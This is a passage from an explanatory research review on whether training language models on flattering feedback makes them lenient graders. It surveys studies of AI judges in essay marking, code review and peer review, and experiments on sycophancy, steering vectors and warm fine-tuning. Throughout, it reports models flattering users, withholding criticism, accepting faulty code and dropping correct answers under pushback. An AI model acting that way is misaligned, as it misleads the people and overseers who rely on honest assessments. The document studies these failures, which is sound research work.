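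A judge that marks harshly on average can still be lenient towards weak work. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, give the full results of the test at three British universities mentioned earlier. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 0.8 to 4.2 points out of 100 below the human markers on average, depending on the model and the university. But they gave 11.6 points more than the human markers to assignments that people had marked below 50, and 11.9 points fewer to first-class ones. When the human marks for two assignments differed by 10 points, the models' marks differed by only about 2.5 or 3.

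All three models also erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors had been independent, so averaging their marks left most of the problem in place.

Some of this pattern would appear even if a model marked perfectly. An essay with a very low human mark is more likely than most to have had a marker who was too strict that day, so a judge that gave it the mark it deserved would look lenient. Sunkavalli checked for this by sorting the English essays by one rater's marks and comparing the models' marks with the other rater's. The models' marks still leaned towards the middle in two of the four sets of essays. This leaning disappeared in the third set, and in the fourth the models were relatively more generous to the stronger essays. Figures like the 11.6 points are therefore probably too high, though the effect seems to be real for some kinds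 of essay.

Some models are clearly generous overall, like the two versions of ChatGPT in Cardiff University's study. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), human graders gave 764 Estonian exam essays an average of 13.95 points out of 27, while a version of the model grader labeled "GPT-harsh" gave them an average of 18.2.

### Code review

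Researchers can check whether a judge was right to accept a piece of code by running tests on it. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 patches, or proposed changes, for Django, a web framework. AI agents had written the patches, which all passed a benchmark's ordinary tests. After running stricter tests and checking the labels, the researchers counted 55 patches as wrong. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers.

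Across all the reviews, the models accepted wrong patches 59% of the time and rejected correct ones 9% of the time. More effort helped, with Claude Haiku 5.5 accepting 78% of the wrong patches at low effort and 51% at high effort. This suggests that much of its leniency came from missing faults. However, some of the acceptances may have been reasonable, because the original request may not have required what the failing test checked for 32 of the 55 wrong patches.

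*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns of the opposite problem, that models can reject correct code, especially when the prompt asks for more than a verdict. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment with six newer models on short Python and Java programs. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix, the newer models rejected 20.3% of supposedly correct programs under the original scoring, compared with an average of 60.7% in the original results.

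Many of those programs were wrongly labeled as correct, which evidently made the models look harsher than they were. The released code for one benchmark never ran its own tests, and Farrag later found defects in 79 programs that had passed a first audit of the labels. With corrected labels, the six models rejected 3.7% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict and 5.9% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. They accepted about 1% of buggy programs either way.

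Pc and P+ make it possible to compare these results with the trivia judges. The values for the code reviewers below are calculated from the overall acceptance rates, using Farrag's verdict-only prompt:

| Judges and task | Pc | P+ | Wrong work accepted | Right work accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, trivia answers | 0.70 | 0.87 | 26% | 96% |
| JudgeLM-7B, trivia answers | 0.68 | 0.19 | 6% | 74% |
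| Three Claude 5.5 models, Django patches | 0.33 | 0.87 | 59% | 91% |
| Six newer models, short programs | 0.95 | about 0.2 | 1% | 96% |

The Claude models leaned towards acceptance as strongly as Mistral-7B did, but they accepted more than twice as much wrong work because they were worse at distinguishing it from correct work. Their task was much harder, since every patch had already passed one set of tests. Claude Haiku 5.5 was also one of Farrag's six reviewers. It ran there at high effort, the same setting at which it accepted half of the wrong Django patches, so its leniency in the Django study can't be a fixed trait of the model.

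Harshness varies just as widely. Farrag cites RTLReview-Bench, a test in which twelve current models reviewed hardware designs. The share of correct designs they rejected ranged from 2% to 59% across models, and all but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs.

*Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared its judge with human reviewers, which neither Shen and colleagues nor Farrag did. The judge disagreed with the human consensus on 25 patches, and in 22 of those cases it was too lenient, accepting a patch that people considered invalid. The human raters had at first disagreed about 14 of the 22, so most of the lenient verdicts were on debatable patches. In ten of the 25 disagreements, the judge had overlooked or misapplied a requirement in its marking scheme.

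### Scientific peer review

Models often give generous scores in peer review, though again not always. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had twelve models review 898 papers submitted to NeurIPS and ICLR, two machine-learning conferences that used ten-point scales. Most of the models rated papers higher than the human reviewers had. Llama 3.3 70B gave the highest scores in several comparisons, at 1.5 to 2.4 points above the human average. GPT-5.4 scored about half a point below the human average in both years of ICLR papers.

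Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, found a similar split on 300 papers from ICLR 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated every kind of paper higher than the human reviewers did. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 didn't differ significantly from the human reviewers on rejected papers or posters, but they were harsher on the papers chosen for talks, which are usually the strongest. All three models rated accepted papers above rejected ones, but none rated talks significantly above posters, though the human reviewers did.

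In some studies the generous models barely distinguish good papers from bad ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) gives the following results for ICLR papers:

| Reviewer | Average score | Gap between accepted and rejected papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 4.3 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 | 6.8 | 0.87 |
| Llama and Qwen | 7.9 | almost none |

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports an even flatter pattern. Human reviewers gave an average of 3.4 to clear rejections, 5.4 to borderline papers and 6.8 to clear acceptances. Two open-weight models, reading only the text, gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. By the definition above, the models are very lenient, scoring the worst papers more than 3.5 points higher than the human reviewers did. But this leniency comes from scoring all papers about 7 rather than from favouring weak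 ones, and subtracting two points from every score would not make the scores more informative.

Errors in the human scores don't easily explain this. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) sorts papers into quality bands by one human review, then compares the remaining human reviews with reviews written entirely by language models. An unlucky score in the sorting review would affect both sets equally. The model-written reviews still gave higher scores in every band, and their scores hardly rose as the papers got better.

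The same model can be lenient in one setting and harsh in another. Llama 3.3 70B was among the most lenient reviewers of scientific papers and slightly lenient with the Brazilian essays, but it scored the English essays lower than the trained raters did, by 19% of the scale.

A model that flatters its users can still mark more harshly than human markers on average. Vennemeyer and colleagues found excessive praise in 15% of GPT-5.4's replies to users, yet its average marks were below the human ones for both the British assignments and the ICLR papers that Li and colleagues used. This doesn't rule out transfer from flattery to marking, because GPT-5.4 might have been even harsher if its training had contained no flattery.

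## Is flattery aimed at the user or part of the model's judgement?

Training on flattering feedback might teach a model to overpraise people's work to them without changing how it judges that work. The model could then overpraise a student's essay in conversation and still grade it accurately for the school, much as someone may tell a friend that a dull novel is gripping but give it two stars in an anonymous review. But repeatedly praising weak work might also lower the model's standards, in which case it would grade the essay too generously as well.

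### The argument for transfer

The argument that flattering feedback data produce a lenient grader has three premises:

1. The training changes a disposition of the model, and not only the wording of its comments.
2. The disposition stays active when there is no user to please.
3. It raises the score, and not only the tone of the prose.

The argument about graders needs all three premises. The argument about reviewers works without the premise about absent users, because a reviewer sends its verdict to the author.

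Training on flattering feedback might create a disposition, meaning a tendency that appears across many kinds of prompt, including kinds absent from the training data. A comment on an essay is already an assessment of it. If training makes "you support your claim well" more probable after an essay with no evidence, it may do so by weakening the model's response to missing evidence, which a grader also depends on. The best objection is that training can produce the same comments with a smaller change to the model. Much praise is formulaic, so the model could learn to open with "This is a thoughtful piece" whatever the essay is like, and process essays exactly as before. Nik Khah and Bahreini's models are a partial precedent, since training changed the stories they wrote much more than the stories they preferred.

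In flattering feedback data, all the work belongs to the user, so those examples can't teach the model to treat strangers' work differently. This is the reason to expect the tendency to flatter to carry over when the model grades. But models also train on pretraining text, which includes plenty of hostile reviews of absent authors, and a model could learn from it that praise belongs to a particular kind of conversation. In Sharma and colleagues' test, assistants changed their comments when the user merely hinted at having a stake in the text. A grading prompt usually contains no such hint, which is probably the most serious objection to the argument.

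The premise about scores faces the objection that prose and marks can come apart. A teacher can write an encouraging paragraph above a 2. Feedback data probably contain few numbers, so training on them may leave the step from essay to mark untouched. However, many judges write their reasons before the score, and a model produces each token in the light of the ones before it. If x is the work, C the instructions, z the reasons and s the score, then

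average score = Σ P(z | x, C) × E(s | x, C, z)

where the sum runs over all the reasons that the judge might write, and E is the average score that follows them. Suppose that a judge writes favorable reasons for the driverless-car essay 30% of the time, and that it gives a 4 after favorable reasons and a 2 after critical ones. Its average mark is 2.6. If flattering data raise the share of favorable reasons to 60%, the average becomes 3.2, even though the model turns reasons into marks exactly as before. A judge that gives its number first would escape this effect.

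### Four accounts of what the model learns

Suppose that flattering data do change more than a few stock phrases. There are at least four things that the model might have learned.

The model might have learned *politeness towards the person addressed*. Its assessment would then stay the same, but it would tell the author something kinder. A task in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) isolates this possibility. In the prompt, someone has baked a cake and asked the user, who knows a lot about baking, how it tasted. The prompt gives the user's real opinion, from 1 to 5 stars, and the model has to choose what the user should say. The prompt fixes the rating, so any excess kindness must come from the choice of words.

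The model might instead have acquired *an agreeable character* that is generous and accommodating no matter whose work it is judging. Such a model would speak well of an absent student's essay, and it would probably also accept doubtful claims too easily. Because it accommodates the person asking, it should also judge work harshly when that person clearly wants it to.

A third possibility is *a changed estimate of quality*. In this case, the model internally rates the essay that deserves a 2 as a 4, and both the comment and the mark follow from that rating. The kind of praise that models give is at least compatible with this. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that excessive praise was mostly for insight, and that praise for completing a task successfully was much less often excessive. A model that calls an ordinary remark unusually nuanced may be misjudging the remark, though "nuanced" may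 also just be a stock compliment.

Finally, the model might have picked up *a habit of high marks*, making favorable verdicts such as "ready to submit" or 8 out of 10 more likely whatever analysis comes before them. Peer review offers some support, because most of the models that Li and colleagues tested rated papers higher than human reviewers did, even with no author in the conversation. But GPT-5.4-mini gave lower ratings than the reviewers on all three sets of papers. Most models also gave higher confidence scores than the reviewers, including some that gave low ratings. A general habit of choosing high numbers wouldn't produce that combination.

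The accounts make different predictions about how flattering data would change a model's behavior:

| Account | Output | User's work | Third party's work | Model's own work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | Prose | Kinder | No change | No change |
| Politeness | Score | Higher if the user will see it | No change | No change |
| Agreeable character | Prose | Kinder | Kinder, unless the prompt invites severity | Unclear, since the character might be modest |
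| Agreeable character | Score | Higher | Higher, unless the prompt invites severity | Unclear |
| Changed estimate | Prose | Kinder | Kinder | Kinder |
| Changed estimate | Score | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Habit of high marks | Prose | Same faults listed, kinder verdict | Same faults listed, kinder verdict | Same faults listed, kinder verdict |
| Habit of high marks | Score | Higher | Higher | Higher |

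All four explanations predict kinder verdicts on the user's work, so feedback to users can't distinguish between them. Scores for a third party's work are more informative, because only politeness predicts no change there. A mismatch between the listed faults and the mark would point to a habit of giving high marks. An agreeable character and a changed estimate are harder to separate. One test would be to tell the model to be strict, which should make an agreeable model less lenient. A model with a changed estimate might use harsher words but still overlook the missing evidence.

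The accounts can also be true together, in different proportions for different models.

### The same post from a stranger and from the user

Researchers can test whether sycophancy needs a user by keeping the content fixed and changing whom it is attributed to. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) describes a small change of this kind, in which the prompt attributes a belief either to the user, in the first person, or to a professor, referred to as "they". The first-person version produced more sycophancy, according to the summary in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026).

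Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) made the comparison with whole posts in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*. They took 200 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and gave each one to seven models in two ways. The independent version asked the model to comment on "the narrator's actions" in five different wordings, and the majority verdict counted. The user-facing version was the post alone, sent as a user's message. GPT-4.1 then labeled whether each response implied that the person had acted wrongly, regardless of the response's tone, so a gentle reply that found fault counted as critical.

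In one post, a juror recognized the defendant as a bully from college, kept quiet about it and pushed the other jurors towards a conviction. A model called this highly unethical and a severe breach of a juror's duty when the prompt asked about the post's narrator, but when the juror was the user, it suggested that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 found fault in 94% of the posts when judging independently, but withheld 27.7% of those criticisms when replying to the user. Llama 3.3 70B found fault in 87.5% and withheld 46.3%. Claude therefore criticized the narrator in its replies to about 68% of all the posts, and Llama in about 47%. The models rarely criticized a narrator they had cleared when judging independently. Claude never did, but it had cleared only 12 narrators, so it had few opportunities.

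The models also softened their replies to 400 posts from a forum for unpopular opinions, though they rarely went from disagreement to full agreement. Llama turned 46.8% of its disagreements into partial agreement, and GPT-4o turned 13.2%.

These results suggest politeness, because the models gave a critical verdict on a person presented as a stranger and dropped it when that person was presented as the user. But the stranger prompt included a request for an evaluation while the user prompt included no request at all, so a model may have left out its verdict because nobody had asked for one.

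In a further comparison that avoids this problem, Li, Menon and colleagues added a line to the models' standing instructions saying that the user had recently been feeling lonely, angry, happy and so on, and compared the replies with the earlier user-facing ones. Neither version asked for an evaluation. Loneliness raised the share of withheld criticisms by 12.9 percentage points on average, distress by 10.3 and joy by 7.8. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the increases ranged from 17.1 to 25.0 points. Joy gives little reason to withhold criticism, so part of the effect may come from any mention of feelings, which makes the exchange look more like companionship. On the opinion posts, the models mostly shifted to taking no position. When GPT-4o's instructions said that the user had been angry, the share of its disagreements that turned into no stance rose by 63.2 points.

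So information about the user can change a model's verdict on identical content, not only its tone. This supports the premise about scores when the author is the person reading the reply. It is much weaker evidence against the premise about absent users, because the study measured how much more lenient a model was with users than with strangers. Suppose flattering data raised a model's marks by half a point for everyone and by another half point for users. The comparison would detect only the second half point, but a model used as a grader would still add the first to strangers' marks.

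### A user's objection and a judge's comparison

*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) compared how a model responds when a user objects with how it rules on the same arguments when acting as a judge. Kim and Khashabi had eight models answer multiple-choice questions from five datasets and explain their reasoning. For each model, they then picked questions that another model had answered differently. The first model was right in about half of these cases, and the other model was right in the rest.

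The first model then saw the other model's full reasoning in one of two settings. In the conversation, the reasoning arrived as a user's rebuttal. In the judging setting, a single prompt presented the question with both answers and asked which was more accurate. The averages across the eight models were as follows:

| Setting | Switched to the other answer | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer | Pc | P+ |
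|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's rebuttal | 56% | 45% | 66% | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Side-by-side judging | 44% | 31% | 56% | 0.25 | 0.41 |

The last two columns come from applying Thakur and colleagues' model of a judge to these averages, counting a switch as accepting the other answer. The models were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones in both settings (Pc). The main difference was that they accepted the other answer more often when they couldn't tell (P+). A user's objection therefore affected the models roughly as a lenient bias affects a judge.

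The difference varied a lot between models. Llama 3.3 70B switched in 86.0% of cases after a user's rebuttal and 56.5% as a judge, while DeepSeek V3's rates were 36.5% and 31.7%. GPT-4o mini instead switched less often after a rebuttal (37.6%) than as a judge (46.1%).

Wording mattered even more than setting. When the user wrote only "The answer should be C", the models switched 84.5% of the time, possibly because this read like an instruction. When a formal prompt gave only the answer, with a request to weigh it against the model's earlier analysis, they switched 24.1% of the time.

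A rebuttal also comes last, after the model has given its answer, so its effect may not come entirely from deference to the user. Even the judges, with no user to please, abandoned 31% of their correct answers, which looks more like ordinary error than flattery.

The experiment has some bearing on whether a judge's favorable reasons raise the score it gives afterward. Models gave up a right answer 16.4% of the time when the rebuttal contained only an answer in formal wording. This rose to 34.3% when the rebuttal included about half of the other model's reasoning toward a wrong answer, and to 45.2% when it included all of it. A judge's own overgenerous reasons could affect its score in the same way, though a model may treat text it has just written differently from text a user supplies.

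### When the user's gain is someone else's loss

A generous verdict sometimes costs another person something. Ben Natan and Tsur (2026), in *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, tested this with bets. Their prompts describe a bet between the user and a friend on a factual question, such as which mountain is the tallest, and ask who wins. They used 100 questions in four versions each, varying who was right and whose claim came first, and ran every prompt 50 times. A model that paid no attention to which of the two was the user would name the user as the winner half the time. Averaging the four versions gives these results:

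| Model | Named the user when the user was right | Named the user when the friend was right | Named the user overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 94.0% | 18.2% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | 84.8% | 21.2% | 53.0% |
| Mistral Large | 84.6% | 6.0% | 45.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 82.8% | 3.4% | 43.1% |

Gemini and GPT-4o favored the user, while Mistral and Claude favored the friend. Claude wrongly denied the user a win about 17% of the time. All four models also leaned towards whichever claim came second, which added to Gemini's bias towards the user. Gemini wrongly named the user the winner in 12.5% of cases when the user's claim came first and in 23.9% when it came second.

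The bias towards the friend disappeared in prompts without a bet, where either the user or the friend had answered a question and the user asked "Am I right?" or "Is my friend right?" All four models judged the user's answers correct more often than the friend's, though for one model the difference was within the margin of error.

Ben Natan and Tsur speculate that Claude and Mistral overcompensate because human raters were told to reward fairness, but they didn't test this. They also overstate the statistical significance of their results. They set the models to always give their most probable answer, so the 50 repeats were mostly copies, and the real sample is closer to 100 questions than to 20,000 prompts.

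The result matters for grading because the same model can favor or disfavor a user depending on who else the prompt mentions, which a fixed tendency to be agreeable to users doesn't predict. But a prompt asking for a mark from 1 to 6 rarely mentions anyone who would lose from a generous mark, so the overcompensation may not occur there. It seems more likely in a pairwise comparison that names both authors and identifies one as the user.

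### Deference without a conversation

A judge may be unsafe even when nobody in the prompt wants a good mark, although these experiments could suggest otherwise. The evidence comes from *Pander Score* (2026), which measures how far a model's stated confidence in a claim moves with the stance implied by the prompt. In conversation, the current flagship models ranged from about zero for Claude Fable 5 to +28 for GLM-5.2. When the prompts were instructions, all 18 models tested became much more likely to go along with claims they would dispute in conversation.

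If the grading instructions called the essay "one of our strongest entries", a judge might accept the description even with no user to flatter. An agreeable character would explain this better than politeness would, although some deference to instructions is just part of doing a task. Attribution can also change a score when no human author is involved. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), authorship labels changed a judge's scores for identical research proposals, whether or not the labels were true.

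Politeness still explains more of the framing results than the other accounts do. Neither a changed estimate nor a uniform habit of giving high marks can by itself explain why the same model gives different verdicts on the same post. Vennemeyer and colleagues saw excessive praise rise when users added "What do you think?" to otherwise identical contributions, which also supports the politeness account.

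But politeness explains only the difference in leniency between settings. The leniency that remains when a model grades a stranger's work could come from flattering data, missed faults or something else, and changing the framing can't show which.

### Praise and agreement inside the model

Researchers can examine a model's internal activity for signs that flattery is more than wording. For example, they can compute a *steering vector*, a list of numbers, by averaging the activity over examples that show a behavior and subtracting the average over examples that don't. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activity while the model runs makes the behavior more common, and subtracting it makes it rarer.

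If h is the activity at one layer of the network, the calculation is

w = (average h with the behavior) − (average h without it)

h′ = h + αw

where w is the steering vector, α sets the strength and direction of the push, and h′ is the activity that passes on to the next layer.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, built vectors for agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. Most of their examples were simple sums and facts. In one, a user says 18 − 12 is 5, and the model calls the user brilliant and repeats the wrong answer. They could add or remove the praise without changing the answer, so they could check whether praise and agreement shared a direction in the model.

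Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In Qwen3 30B, the similarity between the direction for praise and the directions for true and false agreement stayed below 0.2 at every layer. The two agreement directions were almost identical in the early layers, with a similarity of about 0.99, but their similarity had fallen to about 0.07 by layer 25.

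Steering also mostly changed the behaviors separately. In Qwen3 30B, the praise vector changed the rate of praise by an average of 9.3 percentage points across layers, and its largest effect on agreement averaged 0.4 points. The separation was less clean in Llama 3.1 8B, where the figures were 38.8 and 7.9 points.

If one agreeable character produced both praise and agreement, changing either alone should be hard. The finding therefore counts against the simplest version of that account. It also makes it more plausible that training could teach a model to praise people without changing much else, which weakens the premise that flattering data change a general disposition.

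However, the study tested praise of the person, such as "You are fantastic", which has little to do with assessing work. The prompts cast the user as a mathematics professor so that praise for easy sums would be plainly excessive. The researchers measured how steering affected praise by having the model complete the phrase "you are" with an adjective. Vennemeyer and colleagues' later study found that most excessive praise in ordinary replies concerns the user's work. Finding a separate direction for calling people brilliant doesn't show that there is also one for calling a weak essay strong. That second kind of praise might still use some of the same mechanisms as grading.

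### Steering a model towards the role of judge

In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) took vectors for roles, including one called Judge, from a public library. Each vector captured the difference between a model's activity when playing the role and when acting as an ordinary assistant. None was made with sycophancy in mind.

The test used 300 philosophy questions in which the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers. Without steering, Gemma 2 27B chose the answer matching the user's opinion 59.7% of the time, and Qwen 3 32B did so 84% of the time. Adding the Judge vector lowered these rates by 9.3 and 4.4 percentage points. The researchers also compared the role vectors' effects on the log-odds of the sycophantic answer with those of a vector built from examples of sycophancy. On average, the Judge, Skeptic and Devil's Advocate vectors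 had 68% of the specialized vector's effect on Gemma and 98% on Qwen.

The Qwen result is weaker than it looks because random vectors of the same strength produced, on average, nearly half of the Judge vector's effect on the log-odds. Part of the reduction may therefore come from disturbing the model in almost any direction. Random vectors had much less effect on Gemma.

The role names are also an unreliable guide to what the vectors do. Gemma's Judge vector was more similar to its Peacekeeper vector than to its Skeptic or Devil's Advocate vectors. The Scientist and Contrarian vectors reduced sycophancy in both models, but the researchers had to add them in Gemma and subtract them in Qwen.

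If a grading prompt puts a model into a state like the one the Judge vector produces, the role itself may protect against some sycophancy. That would help explain why Kim and Khashabi's models were usually less sycophantic as judges. But the steering study didn't test whether grading prompts have this effect, and it tested agreement with opinions, not praise.

One of its examples shows that a model's tone can change without its verdict changing. A user posing as the philosopher John Locke asked Gemma to evaluate his views. The unsteered model called it an honor to converse with "such an influential mind" and sided with him. With the Skeptic vector, it replied, "I must respectfully disagree", but it chose the same answer to the accompanying two-option question. This is a single case, but a researcher who read only the prose would have concluded that the steering had changed the model's judgement.

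Steering experiments like these can't show what flattering data would do to a model. They shift a trained model's activations in one direction at one layer, whereas training changes weights throughout the network and need not follow any direction researchers have identified. Training could still increase praise and agreement together if the examples contained both. A comment that overpraises an essay, for instance, often accepts its argument too. Vennemeyer and colleagues note that even a steering vector can shift several behaviors at once if it is derived from examples that mix them.

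A more direct test would record a model's internal activity on grading prompts before and after training on flattering feedback. If its activity for weak essays became more like its activity for strong ones, regardless of who wrote them, that would be evidence that training had changed the model's estimate of quality. If this happened only when the user was the author, politeness would be the better explanation.

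## Experiments that change a model and then test its judging

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a model on flattering feedback and then measured the marks it gives to other people's work, so the evidence on whether such training makes a model a more lenient judge is indirect. Researchers have followed models through training and tested how they judge, but the training wasn't aimed at flattery. They have also trained models to be warm or sycophantic without testing them as judges, and have shifted judges' marks with prompts, notes and steering vectors, without training.

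### Stories that changed and a taste that barely moved

Nik Khah and Bahreini found that training made models write more predictable stories but barely changed their preference for such stories when judging. They used seven checkpoints from two model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, which have public checkpoints from every stage of training. Each checkpoint wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, one of which asked for a story about the last phone call ever made.

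To measure how predictable a story was, they fed it to another model and averaged that model's surprise at each token:

surprise = −(1/T) Σ log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

where T is the number of tokens in the story and the sum runs over all of them. The unit is the nat, and a lower score means a more predictable story. With the other family's base model as the reader, the base models' stories averaged 1.9 nats per token for OLMo-2 and 2.1 for Zephyr. The fall from there came almost entirely at SFT, and preference training (DPO) didn't make the stories any more predictable to this outside reader.

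Testing the judges was harder because base models don't reliably follow instructions. The researchers showed each checkpoint two stories by the other family, followed by an unfinished sentence that would end by naming the better one, and measured the probability that the next token would be "A" or "B". They averaged the results over both story orders to remove any preference for one position. Every checkpoint could do the task at least well enough to prefer a story to the same words in random order 88% of the time or more.

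Each judge compared 200 pairs, and the researchers fitted

p = a + b × (difference in surprise) + c × (difference in log length)

where p is the probability of picking one story over the other. A negative b means that the judge prefers the more predictable story. If judging followed writing, b would become more negative as training went on. The estimates of b were as follows:

| Family | Base | SFT | DPO | Final stage |
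|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | −0.057 | −0.048 | −0.064 | −0.069 |
| Zephyr | +0.024 | +0.023 | +0.076 | same as DPO |

In OLMo-2, b fell by only 0.012. The two stories in an average pair differed by 0.40 nats, so the judge's preference for the more predictable story grew by about half a percentage point. In Zephyr's judges, b rose.

The true change could be larger than these estimates. Nik Khah and Bahreini resampled their data 5,000 times to estimate how much the preference could have grown. With surprise measured by the judge's own base model, the one-sided 95% upper bound on this growth for OLMo-2's final judge was 0.060 per nat. That is 2.7 percentage points on an average pair (0.060 × 0.45) and 4.9 points on a pair with an unusually large difference (0.060 × 0.82). OLMo-2's base judge favoured predictable stories by only about 2.6 points, so the data can't rule out that training doubled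 the preference.

Even these bounds may be too low. Stories written for the same prompt resemble one another, so for estimating uncertainty the study has ten observations, not 200. The pairs also compare stories from different training stages, so a judge biased against the trained models' stories for some unrelated reason would appear to be biased against predictability. When the researchers adjusted for training stage, some estimates changed sign, and the researchers make no claim about whether the judges favor or penalize predictability. They then tried to build fairer pairs from a single checkpoint, but the less predictable stories contradicted themselves too often, and the researchers never ran the judges on those pairs.

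Training changed the judges, but not by giving them the preferences that their own writing would suggest. Zephyr's preference for longer stories more than doubled, while OLMo-2's judges moved further towards shorter ones. When asked which story was "more creative", every trained judge failed the scrambled-text test that both base models had passed. Zephyr's SFT judge chose the scrambled version 87% of the time.

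The null result for predictability counts against assuming that flattery carries over to judging just because a model uses the same weights for both. But it is weak evidence of how large an effect flattering data would have. A flattering comment, unlike a story, is itself a verdict on a piece of work. Flattery is also a mistake about quality, whereas predictability is a property of a text that a judge may reasonably like or dislike.

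Habits that researchers group together can respond differently to the same training. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, SFT raised social sycophancy in all three model families but made all three less likely to give up a right answer when a user pushed back. For OLMo 3, the rate of giving up right answers fell from 78.4% to 60.5%. A study of flattery and judging would have to measure both, because measuring one can't replace measuring the other.

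### Training a model to be agreeable

Making a model's tone warmer can make its answers less accurate. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer while keeping the content. They fine-tuned five models on these replies, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. Error rates rose by between 4.9 and 8.6 percentage points, depending on the set of questions. When the user also stated a false belief, warm training raised error rates by 11 points.

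Fine-tuning in general doesn't explain this. Two of the models were also fine-tuned on cold, blunt versions of the same replies, and the changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease. The warm models still did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for one drop by the smallest model.

None of the tasks involved judging a piece of work. The result still bears on judging, because errors rose even on plain questions where the user had expressed no opinion or feeling for the model to agree with. If warm training makes a model less careful about facts in general, it could also make a grader less careful about faults. This is probably the best indirect evidence for transfer, although a warm tone isn't praise and the examples contained no deliberate misjudgments.

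An informal follow-up tried smaller changes of style. One copy of a model was trained on replies that differed from the originals only in opening with a compliment to the user, and another on replies with added emoji. The copies were tested in nine scripted conversations with a user who became increasingly delusional. A warm copy pushed back less than a control copy, and a cold one pushed back more. The compliments may have made the model slightly worse, and the effect of the emoji was within the margin of error. This experiment didn't include a judging task either, but it suggests that a model can learn to open with a compliment and otherwise reply almost as before, which is what would happen if flattering data taught only stock phrases.

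Sycophancy itself spreads easily from one subject to another. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on sycophantic answers to legal or medical questions, then asked them about finance, security and sports. They compared the rate of sycophantic answers in the training subject, p₁, with the rate in a new subject, p₂, and found that across models and training settings

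Φ⁻¹(p₂) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p₁)

Here Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a rate between 0 and 1 to an unbounded scale, and α and β are the intercept and slope of a straight line. For sycophancy, the line was close to p₂ = p₁, so a model that gave sycophantic answers to 60% of legal questions would give them to about 60% of financial ones.

Unsafe advice spread less readily than sycophancy, and the researchers could limit its spread by training only the last few layers of the network. This did not limit the spread of sycophancy. The researchers suggest that models treat the new subjects as if they had trained on them.

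On this evidence, a model that learns to flatter essays will probably flatter code and business plans as well. But the trained models only ever gave advice to a user, and that role stays the same when the subject changes from law to finance. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test a change of role from giving feedback to grading, where the subject may stay the same.

Sycophancy seems to spread much less to other kinds of misbehavior. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on sycophantic answers, then measured how often they repeated common falsehoods, complied with harmful requests, lied on factual questions and gave worrying answers to open-ended ones. Each measure rose by less than 5 percentage points over the original model, but they didn't test the models' judging.

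Mukherjee and colleagues' results suggest that sycophancy could transfer almost completely to grading if lenient grading is the same habit in a new setting, while Baek and colleagues' results suggest a small effect if it is a different kind of failure. Grading resembles feedback but has no author to please, and neither study shows which of these matters more. Both also trained models on sycophantic answers to questions, not on flattering comments about users' work.

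### Training on feedback and marks together

A few studies train a model both to write feedback and to mark essays, though for a different purpose. In *FeedEval*, Chu, Kim and Yi (2026) had GPT-5.1 write eight comments on each aspect of thousands of school essays. Three models trained for the task rated the comments on how closely they referred to the essay, how useful they were and how well they matched the marking scheme. The researchers then trained one set of 8-billion-parameter models on the best comments and another on the worst. Both sets also trained on the same human marks. The models trained on the best comments marked new essays more accurately.

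This is the closest thing to evidence that the quality of feedback in the training data affects marking. The models gave each mark before writing its comment, so a misleading comment couldn't affect that mark, though it could affect the marks for later aspects of the same essay.

But the bad comments had various faults, such as being vague or barely related to the essay, and nothing indicates that they were mostly too kind. Chu and colleagues also measured marking by quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalizes large errors more than small ones. Marking too high, too low or erratically can all reduce agreement, so the measure doesn't reveal leniency. The models also trained on the human marks, so they were learning to mark directly. An assistant's ordinary feedback data contains few marks to keep its standards stable, so bad comments could have a larger effect there, or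 they might not affect its marks at all.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Score Prediction*, looked at the opposite direction. Their model, based on Qwen3.5-9B, wrote feedback on an essay and then a mark, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for both:

total reward = reward for an accurate mark + λ × reward for good feedback

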